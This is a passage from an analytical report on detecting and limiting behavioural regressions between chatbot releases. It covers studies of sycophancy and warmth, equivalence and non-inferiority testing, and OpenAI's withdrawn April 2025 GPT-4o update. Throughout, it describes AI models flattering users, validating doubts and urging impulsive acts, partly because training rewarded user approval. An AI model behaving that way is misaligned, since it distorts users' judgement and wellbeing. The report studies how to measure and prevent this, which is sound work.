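Both releases were following instructions to persuade, which assistants don't normally get. The experiment therefore shows how much a campaign would gain from switching to the newer release, but not how much either one changes the opinions of people who just ask about a policy.

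Hackenburg and colleagues also compared persuasion strategies and found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. A company could count these claims without recruiting participants. A version that makes ten more claims might then be 3 points more persuasive. But the researchers varied the strategy, not the number of claims, so other features of the strategies may explain part of the association. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

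### From a large contrast to a small change

A company can rarely test how a 1-point change affects people. The decision experiment would have needed about 100,000 participants instead of 1,500 to reliably detect the effect of one extra point in the supporting share. The alternative is to interpolate, assuming that a small change has a proportionate share of the effect of a large one.

| Outcome | Contrast tested | Measured effect | Smaller change | Straight-line estimate |
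|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to make amends (1–7) | Condemning or endorsing the user | −0.49 | 1 more endorsing conversation in 100 | −0.005 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions (1–7) | Neutral or sycophantic in every session | −0.19 | 1 more sycophantic session in 100 | −0.002 |
| Convergence of choices | 62% or 77% supporting considerations | −0.18 SD | 1 point more | −0.012 SD |
| Sadness when conversations end (0–100) | Cold or warm half of the scale | +6.0 | 0.1 warmer on the scale from −1 to +1 | +0.4 |

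The first row needs the weakest assumptions. If version B flatters the user in 1 more conversation out of 100, one user gets the full effect and the other 99 are unaffected, so the average effect is a hundredth of the full one, or 0.005 points. This assumes that the extra conversations are as flattering as those in the experiment and concern similar conflicts, and that the old version would have condemned the user. Most chatbot conversations meet none of these conditions, so 0.005 points is probably an overestimate. The average also describes the harm poorly, because the one affected user becomes half a point less willing to make amends.

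The same method applies to the largest improvement mentioned so far. If the rate of sycophancy in real conversations about relationships did fall from 25% to 12.5% between two Claude models, an eighth of those conversations would change. Based on the figures from Cheng and colleagues, users' average willingness to make amends would rise by about 0.06 points.

The second row also assumes that effects add up evenly from one session to the next, which they may not.

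The last two rows concern strength, so they depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line seems reasonable for the choices over the range tested, since a comparison across tasks gave nearly the same slope (0.011 standard deviations per point). It is wrong for warmth because it averages a steep rise below +0.5 with a fall above it, so even the direction it predicts could be wrong for a very warm model.

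A behavioral difference may also have to pass a threshold before it affects people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four polarized political issues. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models told to flatter or to push back sometimes did. A company that interpolated from those two extremes would have predicted an effect from standard models, and none appeared.

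### What users notice

Some changes in a model's behavior do harm even though they are too small for anyone to notice. Even a user who labeled every conversation correctly would need about 6,700 conversations with each version to reliably distinguish a flattery rate of 5% from one of 4%. At ten conversations a week, that would take about 13 years per version. By contrast, if a new version ended every reply with a question, most users would probably notice within a day because the change is consistent, even if it did no harm.

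People can miss even large differences in sycophancy when they aren't looking for them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), about 290 people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and the ratings were far apart (d = 2.32). But the questionnaire directed their attention to sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices used both kinds of assistant to solve problems, and 12 said they noticed no difference. Participants also tended to attribute differences in the replies to the task or to how they had phrased their prompts.

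Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic version as objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, they also rewrote replies in the warm, casual tone of a close friend. The tone affected people's judgments of how moral the model was, but it had no significant effect on whether they felt in the right or wanted to make amends. A company that responded to complaints about flattery by softening the tone, or making it more formal, would therefore have made a visible change that left the advice's effect on users the same.

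Users may also like a change that harms them. The people who became less willing to make amends rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. In a separate experiment for the three-week trial's paper, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one to continue with. (User ratings had likewise favored the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.)

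The decision experiment seems to contradict this, since people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But the ordinary chatbot it was compared with already flattered people, whereas the other studies compared flattery with neutrality or criticism. Perhaps people like some flattery but tire of more, as they did with warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The topics also differed, and someone choosing an investment may want less reassurance than someone who has quarreled with a friend.

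People can be hurt when they realize that a model has flattered them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found that some people lost motivation and doubted their work when they realized that the praise that had made them confident was empty. Others valued the validation as emotional support.

### Reactions to the retirement of GPT-4o

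In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that users complained almost immediately and OpenAI apologized. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning." OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would end developers' access that February. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users who campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o described the model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless".

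The difference in character was only part of what people objected to when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) coded 1,482 posts and found emotional attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o's habits and lost the model without notice, or resented having no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined about 57,000 posts, of which 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o and 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. A replacement with identical warmth would have prevented some of these complaints, but others were about how OpenAI made the change.

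The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that losing a familiar chatbot can hurt people, whatever its character. In both the cold and warm groups, sadness at the end of conversations rose in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

These posts don't show how many users were upset, because people who didn't mind had little reason to write. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users by 2026, so even 57,000 different people posting would be a tiny minority. The posts also don't show that GPT-4o was better for the people who miss it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned may lead its users to oppose its retirement, whether or not it is good for them.

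Blind comparisons remove the effect of knowing which model one has lost. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* describes a site where visitors chose between unlabeled replies, and the results they posted were split. People in the decision experiment also didn't know which model they had, and they preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, rating it 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable on five-point scales. But this preference doesn't show that the grief was mistaken, because a three-minute chat about savings is a poor test of what a user loses after a year of confiding in the same model.

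### Users at higher risk

The trials disagree about whether some people are more susceptible to sycophancy. In the three-week trial, its effects were no stronger in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Cheng and colleagues also found little difference by personality or demographics, but sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. In the decision experiment, people who used AI less than once a week benefited less from the ordinary chatbot, perhaps because they were less used to discounting its flattery.

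Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier after four weeks, and that those who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent on ChatGPT. These analyses were exploratory, and because the researchers did not assign these traits, other differences between the groups may explain the results.

Failing to find a susceptible group is weak evidence that none exists. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two halves of its sample as it needs to detect an overall effect of the same size. The three-week trial was barely large enough to find its main effects of d = 0.2.

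Kirk and colleagues instead tracked individuals over the month and counted those who grew sadder at the end of conversations even as they liked the chatbot less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. About 23% showed it. One more person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and these figures again compare opposite halves of the scale. If the effect were proportional to the change in warmth, a release that moved a tenth as far would affect about one person in 230, but the results followed a curve, so that estimate is doubtful.

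Knowing about flattery may protect people only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly from what a chatbot tells them. Users who suspected sycophancy slid into false beliefs much less often than naive ones and quickly saw through a chatbot that flattered constantly, but they remained at some risk from one that flattered less blatantly. The result comes from a mathematical model, not human subjects, but it is another reason to doubt that harm rises linearly with the amount of flattery.

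The people companies worry about most, such as those in a manic episode or a suicidal crisis, are rare in samples of the general public, and ethical rules limit what researchers can expose them to. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. If a new version lowered the emotional health of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. The month-long trial of warmth, with 2,028 people, could not have detected a fall that small.

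## Choosing the smallest difference worth acting on

A company that knows roughly how a behavior affects people still has to decide how much of a change it will accept. The smallest difference that would change its decision is the smallest effect of interest. For an unwelcome change, the company can use this to set a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse a new version can be than a reference version and still pass.

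The company should fix these limits before it sees the results. Someone who already knows that version B flatters 1 point more often than version A can pick a limit that gives the desired answer. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, a reviewer suggested treating differences of up to 7 points as equivalent after the researchers had seen their main results. All five comparisons then passed, but the paper warns that nobody had shown that a 7-point difference is negligible in practice. Kaplan also did not formally fix his 5-point limit before measuring, though he had it in mind when planning his experiments.

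### Where a limit can come from

The best way to justify a limit is by what happens to people on either side of it. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's statistics textbook, gives the example of mental training for drivers aged 75 or older. The training cost $247.50 per person, the drivers' chance of an accident was 7.1%, and an accident cost $22,000. Training everyone was worthwhile if it cut accidents by 25%, so a researcher could use 25% as the smallest effect of interest. (The three figures alone give a lower break-even point, 247.50/(0.071 × 22,000), or about 16%.) A company can set a limit on a trait's rate in a similar way, by choosing a level of harm it will not accept and using experiments on people, like the ones in the previous section, to estimate the rate that would produce it.

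The US FDA's 2016 guidance for drug makers, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness*, allows a new drug to be somewhat less effective than an old one if it preserves enough of the old drug's benefit. Trials of streptokinase, a treatment for heart attacks, showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 points after allowing for chance. The FDA required a newer drug, reteplase, to keep half of that smaller figure, so the margin was 1.05 points. A company that had reduced flattery from 8% to 4% could similarly require later versions to keep half the improvement, a margin of 2 points. The FDA guidance covers only effectiveness. A rise in flattery is closer to a rise in risk, and a draft guideline from the European regulator, the EMA, covers comparisons of risk as well.

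Another approach is to ask what differences people notice. In medical research, the minimal important difference is the smallest change that patients consider meaningful. Anvari and Lakens describe how to estimate it in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*.

1. Measure the outcome, such as mood, at two times.
2. At the second time, also ask people whether they feel the same, a little different or much different. This question is the "anchor".
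3. Group people by their answers.
4. Average the change in score among those who answered "a little". This average is the estimate.

On a mood questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, people who felt a little different had changed by 0.26 points for positive feelings and 0.28 for negative ones. A company could use the same method for a chatbot's warmth by having users rate it before and after an update and then asking them whether the chatbot had become a little warmer or colder.

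Anvari and Lakens recommend the method for questions about subjective experience. It would work poorly for setting a limit on flattery in personal advice, because people often don't notice the flattery and may even prefer it.

When nobody can calculate the consequences of a difference, experts or users can judge them. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials to help them choose a smallest effect of interest, and most were able to. In *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, Schumi and Wittes (2011) suggest asking doctors or patients how much effectiveness they would give up for fewer side effects or a simpler treatment. They doubt that regulators would accept such judgments without further evidence. A company could ask its users how many more flattering conversations per 1,000 they would accept in exchange for ten fewer failed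 tasks.

The weakest justification for a limit is that the test can't detect anything smaller. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, proposes such limits only for cases where no theoretical or practical boundary exists. They depend on the size of the test instead of the effect on users, so a company could make almost any regression acceptable by testing less. With 4,000 conversations per version and separate prompts, the invented company can reliably detect a rise of 1.3 points. With 400, it could detect only a rise of about 4 points or more, so a doubling of flattery would count as too small to matter.

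The detectable difference is still useful for planning. If it is larger than a limit the company chose for other reasons, the company needs a larger test.

### Testing against a limit

An ordinary significance test checks whether a difference is reliably nonzero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is reliably within set limits on either side of zero. The usual equivalence method, which can be applied to a gap between two rates, is to run two one-sided tests, one against each limit.

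1. Fix a limit Δ.
2. Measure the gap D and its standard error SE.
3. Test whether the true gap is above −Δ by calculating (D + Δ)/SE.
4. Test whether the true gap is below +Δ by calculating (Δ − D)/SE.
5. If both results are above 1.645, conclude that the versions are equivalent within the limit.

A multiplier of 1.645 gives each test a 5% error rate, so the versions pass when the 90% interval, D ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends stating the limit in the original units, such as percentage points, rather than as Cohen's d.

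A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new version is worse by more than the margin. Regulators usually apply a stricter error rate of 2.5%, so the new version passes if the upper end of the 95% interval is below the margin.

In the invented example, version B flatters 1.0 point more often than version A, with a standard error of 0.46 points and a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.9. With a 2-point margin, (2 − 1)/0.46 is about 2.2, which is above 1.96, so B passes. With a 0.5-point margin, the result is about −1.1, so B fails. Showing that the difference exceeds 0.5 points would take a minimum-effect test, which requires the whole interval to lie above 0.5, but the interval starts at 0.1. The company therefore can't tell whether the difference is above or below the smaller margin.

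Shared prompts would narrow the interval to between 0.4 and 1.6 points, which still includes 0.5. If the true gap is 1 point, the company needs about 12,500 shared prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the gap exceeds 0.5 points.

Version B passes the 2-point margin even though it is reliably worse than version A. Schumi and Wittes describe a drug that is between 1.5 and 2.7 points worse than the old one, with a margin of 3, and point out that it is both "non-inferior" and "inferior". The FDA guidance includes a similar case. Announcing only that B is "non-inferior" would mislead most readers, but it would be accurate to say that B is worse than A by less than 2 points.

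Passing a non-inferiority test is also weak evidence that a new version is no worse at all. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, studied the margins of 174 medical trials. They assumed that about 69% of new treatments entering such trials are less effective than the old ones. Under that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial still had a 56% chance of being less effective.

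### Why "no significant regression" is not enough

A company might instead release every version that shows no significant regression. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how badly this rule can fail. Suppose a new model is truly 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points, and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that blocks the model only if it is reliably more than 5 points worse would release it 56% of the time. A non-inferiority test would release it less than 0.1% of the time. More noise makes the first rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder to pass.

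The problem gets worse when a company checks many traits or groups of users. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that improved on 31 groups of tasks but was 2.2 points worse on a 32nd, with a tolerance of 2 points. The rule based on detecting harm released it in 99.7% of trials, because correcting for 32 tests made harm even harder to detect. The non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. Its drop was only just past the tolerance, so releasing it would have done little damage. The earlier example is more worrying because the drop was four times the tolerance.

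A non-inferiority rule doesn't need the correction for multiple tests that a search for changes does. If a version has to pass on all 40 traits, one with an unacceptable change in any trait has at most a 5% chance of passing. But good versions often fail too. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing on each trait, and the tests are independent, it will pass all 40 about once in 7,500 attempts. For an 80% chance of passing them all, it needs a 99.4% chance on each. In a small experiment on a public dataset of digits, Zhang and colleagues had too little data to approve any update, including one that improved average accuracy.

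The company does need a correction if it tries several candidates on the same test data and releases whichever passes. In a simulation with 100 candidates that were all slightly past the tolerance, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error rate among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

### Every combination of significant and important

With a limit of 1 point on the rise in flattery, a test can turn out in any of the following ways.

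| 95% interval for the rise, in points | Reliably different from zero? | Compared with the 1-point limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.6 | No | Below | Any rise is too small to matter |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | Yes | Below | Worse, but not by enough to matter |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | Yes | Above | Worse by enough to matter |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | Yes | On both sides | Worse, perhaps by enough to matter |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | No | On both sides | Inconclusive |
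| −1.6 to −0.2 | Yes | Below | Better |

No row combines "not significant" with "important", because an interval that lies entirely above 1 point can't include zero. If a test is too small to detect an important regression, the result will usually be inconclusive. A company that treats inconclusive results as "no change" will therefore release some versions with important regressions.

More data can turn an inconclusive result into a clear one. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, researchers tire people by having them carry heavy boxes to see whether this also affects their mood. The average difference in mood is 0.32 points, and the researchers consider anything under 0.5 negligible. With 15 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. If 200 people per group produced the same averages, the interval would run from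 −0.498 to −0.14, and the researchers could conclude that mood was worse, but not by enough to matter.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The invented company can derive a limit by comparing what it loses if it holds version B back with what its users lose if it releases B. Holding B back has a fixed cost K for retraining and retesting. It also deprives users of B's improvements, worth g per conversation, for the N conversations that take place before a corrected version is ready. Releasing B causes N × d extra flattering conversations, where d is the rise in the flattery rate. Each does harm h, including a share of the cost of any later rollback. The two options are equally bad when

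N × d × h = N × g + K,

so the largest acceptable rise is

d = g/h + K/(N × h).

Suppose version B solves 0.5 more problems per 100 conversations than version A, a corrected version would take 30 days to produce, and the extra work would cost as much as 300,000 solved problems are worth. The table gives the largest acceptable rise, in percentage points, for behaviors of different severity.

| Example of the behavior | Harm of one case, in solved problems | 1 million conversations a day | 10 million conversations a day |
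|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Great question!" | 0.25 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Overpraising a draft | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Wrongly taking the user's side in a marital quarrel | 10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Encouraging someone to stop prescribed medicine | 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |

The limit is inversely proportional to severity, so a behavior that is ten times as harmful has a limit one-tenth as large. More users also lower the limit, but only by spreading the fixed cost K over more conversations. For overpraised drafts, the limit can't fall below 0.5 points however many users there are.

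Version B's 1-point rise would be acceptable on both services if it consisted of "Great question!" openings, only on the smaller service if it consisted of overpraised drafts, and on neither if it consisted of bad advice about marriages. The FDA guidance similarly allows a wider margin for a drug with some other important advantage.

The limit for the most severe behavior is too small for an ordinary test. By the rule of three, the company would need about 500,000 conversations with no cases to show that the rate is below 0.0006%.

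The figures for harm are value judgments. A simpler scheme uses severity only as a category. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of programs that classify text, flags any change beyond a preset threshold and uses the change's severity to determine whether to block the release. In a pilot with 81 comparisons, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

The company also has to decide how sure it needs to be. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means holding back a version that is within the limit, and M the cost of a miss, which means releasing one that is past it. If p is the probability that the version is past the limit, holding it back is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

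p > F/(F + M).

If all gaps seemed equally likely before the test, the data on versions A and B give an 81% chance that the true gap exceeds 0.6 points and a 14% chance that it exceeds 1.5. With the 0.6-point limit, the company should hold B back unless a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss. With the 1.5-point limit, it should release B if the two errors are equally bad, but hold it back if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because any chance above 10% is then enough to justify holding it back.

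*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes software that decides whether to release new versions of systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. By default, it treats 3 points as the smallest regression that matters, sends a release to a human reviewer when the estimated risk of regression reaches 50%, and blocks it at 80%. If these risks are probabilities of a regression that matters, a 50% threshold makes sense only when a needless review is as bad as a released regression. But the paper contrasts the consultant's time that a needless review takes with the production incident that a released regression causes. If the incident were nine times as bad as the needless review, reviews should start at a risk of 10%.

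### What could justify 10 points

Ciaperoni and colleagues used a 10-point threshold for a medical chatbot's advice to seek immediate help only as an illustration, but it is hard to defend for this behavior. A fall from 90% to 81% would stay below the threshold, even though 9 more people in every 100 urgent cases would not be told to seek immediate help. By the cost formula, ignoring the fixed cost, 10 points would be the right threshold only if the new version's other improvements did just enough good to offset one more missed emergency in every 10 urgent conversations.

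*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, also uses 10 points, but for a different reason. It treats a model as equally good in both languages if its scores differ by less than 10 points, which matches the tolerance its creators used when sorting puzzles by difficulty. Four models had detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points, which the paper calls "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The limit is consistent with how the test was built, but that is no reason to think a Korean speaker wouldn't mind the difference.

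In the medical trials that Gladstone and Vach studied, the median margin for yes-or-no outcomes was also 10 points. They note that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. People testing language models face the same temptation, because reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 prompts per version, while a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 15,000.

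A 10-point threshold could be reasonable for a trait with trivial consequences, such as the use of bold type. It could also be used to trigger an immediate investigation, as long as a stricter limit applies to the release.

### When people disagree about what is better

For some traits, such as warmth and refusal, people disagree about which direction is an improvement. An equivalence test suits these traits because it checks both ends of the interval. The company then has to make a decision about a change past either limit, but doesn't automatically count it as a regression. The definition by Ciaperoni and colleagues also counts any change larger than the threshold, in either direction.

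Sometimes the company can split a disputed trait into two rates and get almost everyone to agree on whether each is good or bad. For example, a model's refusals include refusals of harmful requests, which are usually good, and refusals of harmless ones, which are usually bad. The company can then judge an update by a rule from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019), where it is used for software that detects disease. The rule accepts an update if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. The next table applies this rule to refusals with a margin of 1 point, ignoring sampling error.

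| Invented example | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 95% | 3.0% | |
| Candidate 1 | 97% | 5.0% | Rejected: 2 points worse on harmless requests |
| Candidate 2 | 96% | 3.5% | Accepted |

Both candidates refuse more often overall, so the total refusal rate would not show why one is acceptable and the other is not. The two margins need not be equal. A company that considers a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal should set a smaller margin for harmful requests.

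Warmth is harder to divide into good and bad parts, but the company can look at its effects instead. Most people would agree that it is good if users feel supported and bad if they become dependent on the chatbot. A noticeable change can itself upset people who are used to the old character, as the reaction to GPT-4o's retirement showed. A limit based on what users notice therefore suits warmth better than it suits flattery.

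### How small losses add up over many releases

Suppose five successive releases each flatter 1 point more often than the one before, and the company tests enough conversations for each release to pass a 2-point margin.

| | Reference | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Release 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Rise since the previous release | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
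| Rise since the reference | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Every release passes, but the flattery rate more than doubles. Medical researchers call this "biocreep", which can occur when drug B passes a comparison with drug A, and drug C then passes one with drug B. Schumi and Wittes warn that with wide margins, drug C might be worse than a placebo. The definition by Ciaperoni and colleagues has the same weakness because it compares each version only with the one before. Their medical chatbot could fall from 90% to 81%, 72% and 63% without any single change reaching the 10-point threshold.

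Feng and colleagues studied creep in medical software that its makers update repeatedly. In their simulations, creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules that did not control the error rate over the whole series of updates. Rules that did control it made creep much rarer and still approved most of the beneficial updates.

The simplest remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference version. If that reference is the original version and the margin stays at 2 points, release 1 would pass, release 2 would almost certainly fail because it is right at the limit, and release 3 would clearly fail. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins partly on the original trials of the reference drug.

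A fixed reference doesn't protect later improvements. If a release reduced flattery from 4% to 2%, the next one could go back up to almost 6% and still pass. The company should also compare each candidate with the best version so far. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a training system with a broader safeguard, in which accuracy may not drop by more than 5 points on the test set of any earlier release. This rule prevents creep only if the system measures the drop from the earlier release's own score, because small losses can still add up if each is measured from the latest version.

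The company also has to be able to measure the reference version again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays, and each one changed how strictly the model graded. If the company changes its grader, it can use the new one to label stored replies from the reference version, but if it changes the prompts, it needs new replies and has to be able to run that version.

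The main drawback of a fixed reference is that the company's idea of good behavior may change. If it decides that the reference version was too cautious, every version with the intended character will fail the test. The company should then choose a new reference deliberately and record its reasons. If it moved the reference after every release, creep would return.

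## How AI companies flag regressions and decide on release

A limit on flattery protects users only if the company tests for flattery before each release. OpenAI's release process included no such test in April 2025, when the company gave ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. It normally tested such changes one at a time, combined them, and then evaluated the combined model for launch. In this case, the combined model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

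One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding a signal weakens the existing ones even if their own weights stay the same, because training depends on relative weights. For example, if the primary signal makes up 60% of the total reward and the company adds a signal with a fifth of the combined weight of the existing ones, the primary signal's share falls to 50%. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

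The combined model did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those that tested behavior. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

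The only warning came from staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said the update's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favorable numbers, and released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because people tend to rate sycophantic replies more highly, as Cheng and colleagues found. The test was also less independent of the model's training than it looked, since both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings.

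The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

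### Blocking a launch on judgment

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. Under the new rule, indirect measurements or testers' impressions can be enough to block a version, even if A/B test results are good. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to publish known limitations even for small updates.

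The rule is a reasonable response to this failure, but one failure is weak evidence of how well the rule will work. OpenAI described a launch where the testers' doubts proved right, but did not report how often testers doubt versions that turn out to be fine.

In an invented example, 10 of every 100 candidate versions have a serious behavior problem. Testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10, but also about 27 of the 90 good ones. A version that makes them uneasy has a 23% chance (8 in 35) of being bad. By the rule for weighing errors in the previous section, the company should hold it back if releasing a bad version is more than 3.4 times as harmful as delaying a good one. This will often be the case for a chatbot that millions of people ask for personal advice.

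The company can usually turn a vague complaint into a measurement, so it doesn't have to choose between the testers and the numbers. If testers find a version slightly off, staff can collect a few hundred replies from the old and new versions to the same prompts, have a language model describe how they differ, and check those descriptions on fresh replies, as Pope and colleagues did. In April 2025 this would have taken OpenAI much less effort than the rollback, and it might well have shown what the testers had noticed.

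### Sycophancy scores for GPT-5

By August 2025 OpenAI was scoring its models for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score is better. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5, and 0.040 for the reasoning version. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

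The fall on the fixed test was 64%, close to the fall in real use. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because they make it unlikely that GPT-5 had improved only on the test conversations.

OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the grader that produced those scores also produced the published results, the model may partly have learned what that grader penalizes. Results from real traffic don't rule this out, since OpenAI had to grade those replies too. Those results are also only relative, so they don't show how common sycophantic replies still were.

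### Declared regressions in GPT-5.3 Instant

With GPT-5.3 Instant, released in early 2026, OpenAI deliberately changed the model's character to reduce needless caveats and dead ends in conversation. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), reports that the model had become worse in some respects. The table converts the model's scores on challenging prompts into failure rates.

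| Type of content | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 7.0% | 7.4% | 13.4% | Regression |
| Self-harm | 12.6% | 7.7% | 10.5% | Regression from GPT-5.2 |
| Graphic violence | 11.1% | 14.8% | 21.9% | Regression of "low statistical significance" |
| Violent wrongdoing | 3.8% | 3.5% | 7.4% | Regression of "low statistical significance" |
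| Hate | 4.1% | 14.9% | 13.2% | On par or better |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 34.4% | 16.8% | 7.9% | On par or better |

The largest increase since GPT-5.2 was in graphic violence, at 7.1 points. OpenAI played down this increase but reported the 2.8-point increase in self-harm without a similar qualification.

Both descriptions could be correct if the test sets differ in size. By the formula for two separate samples, a change from 14.8% to 21.9% is significant at the 5% level only with at least about 230 prompts, and a change from 7.7% to 10.5% only with more than about 800. (Both thresholds would be lower if the two versions answered the same prompts.) OpenAI may also have given self-harm more weight because it is more serious, or because a test with simulated conversations had shown a slight fall. Those would be good reasons, but readers can't tell which applied, because the table of scores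 has no sample sizes or margins of error.

Graphic violence also looks like the creep described in the previous section. The failure rate rose by 3.7 points and then by another 7.1, nearly doubling over two releases. The second rise, measured against GPT-5.2 alone, could be noise, but the total rise of 10.8 points since GPT-5.1 is harder to dismiss.

In the hate category, whether GPT-5.3 Instant regressed depends on which earlier version it is compared with. It did slightly better than GPT-5.2 Instant but failed more than three times as often as GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI counts hate among the categories where the model is "either on par or improves upon previous launches".

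OpenAI says GPT-5.3 performs better than GPT-5.1 and worse than GPT-5.2 overall. A simple average of the eight scores on challenging prompts puts it slightly below both, at 90.5%, against 90.9% for GPT-5.1 and 91.6% for GPT-5.2. Including the three tests with simulated conversations puts it between the two, as in OpenAI's summary. Any such average depends heavily on the score for non-violent wrongdoing, where failures fell by 26.5 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.3, enough to offset several regressions elsewhere.

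### Reasons for releasing anyway

OpenAI gave a different reason for accepting each of the two regressions it declared. For self-harm, it had checked real conversations during online experiments and had not seen an increase in bad replies. Evidence from real use is usually worth more than a set of hard cases, but OpenAI gave no counts. On the hard cases, the failure rate rose by a little more than a third. If the real rate had risen in the same proportion, a comparison would need about 140 bad replies from the old version to detect the increase reliably. A small experiment could easily find fewer, and then seeing no increase would be weak evidence that the rate hadn't risen. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests disagreed and promised to investigate after launch.

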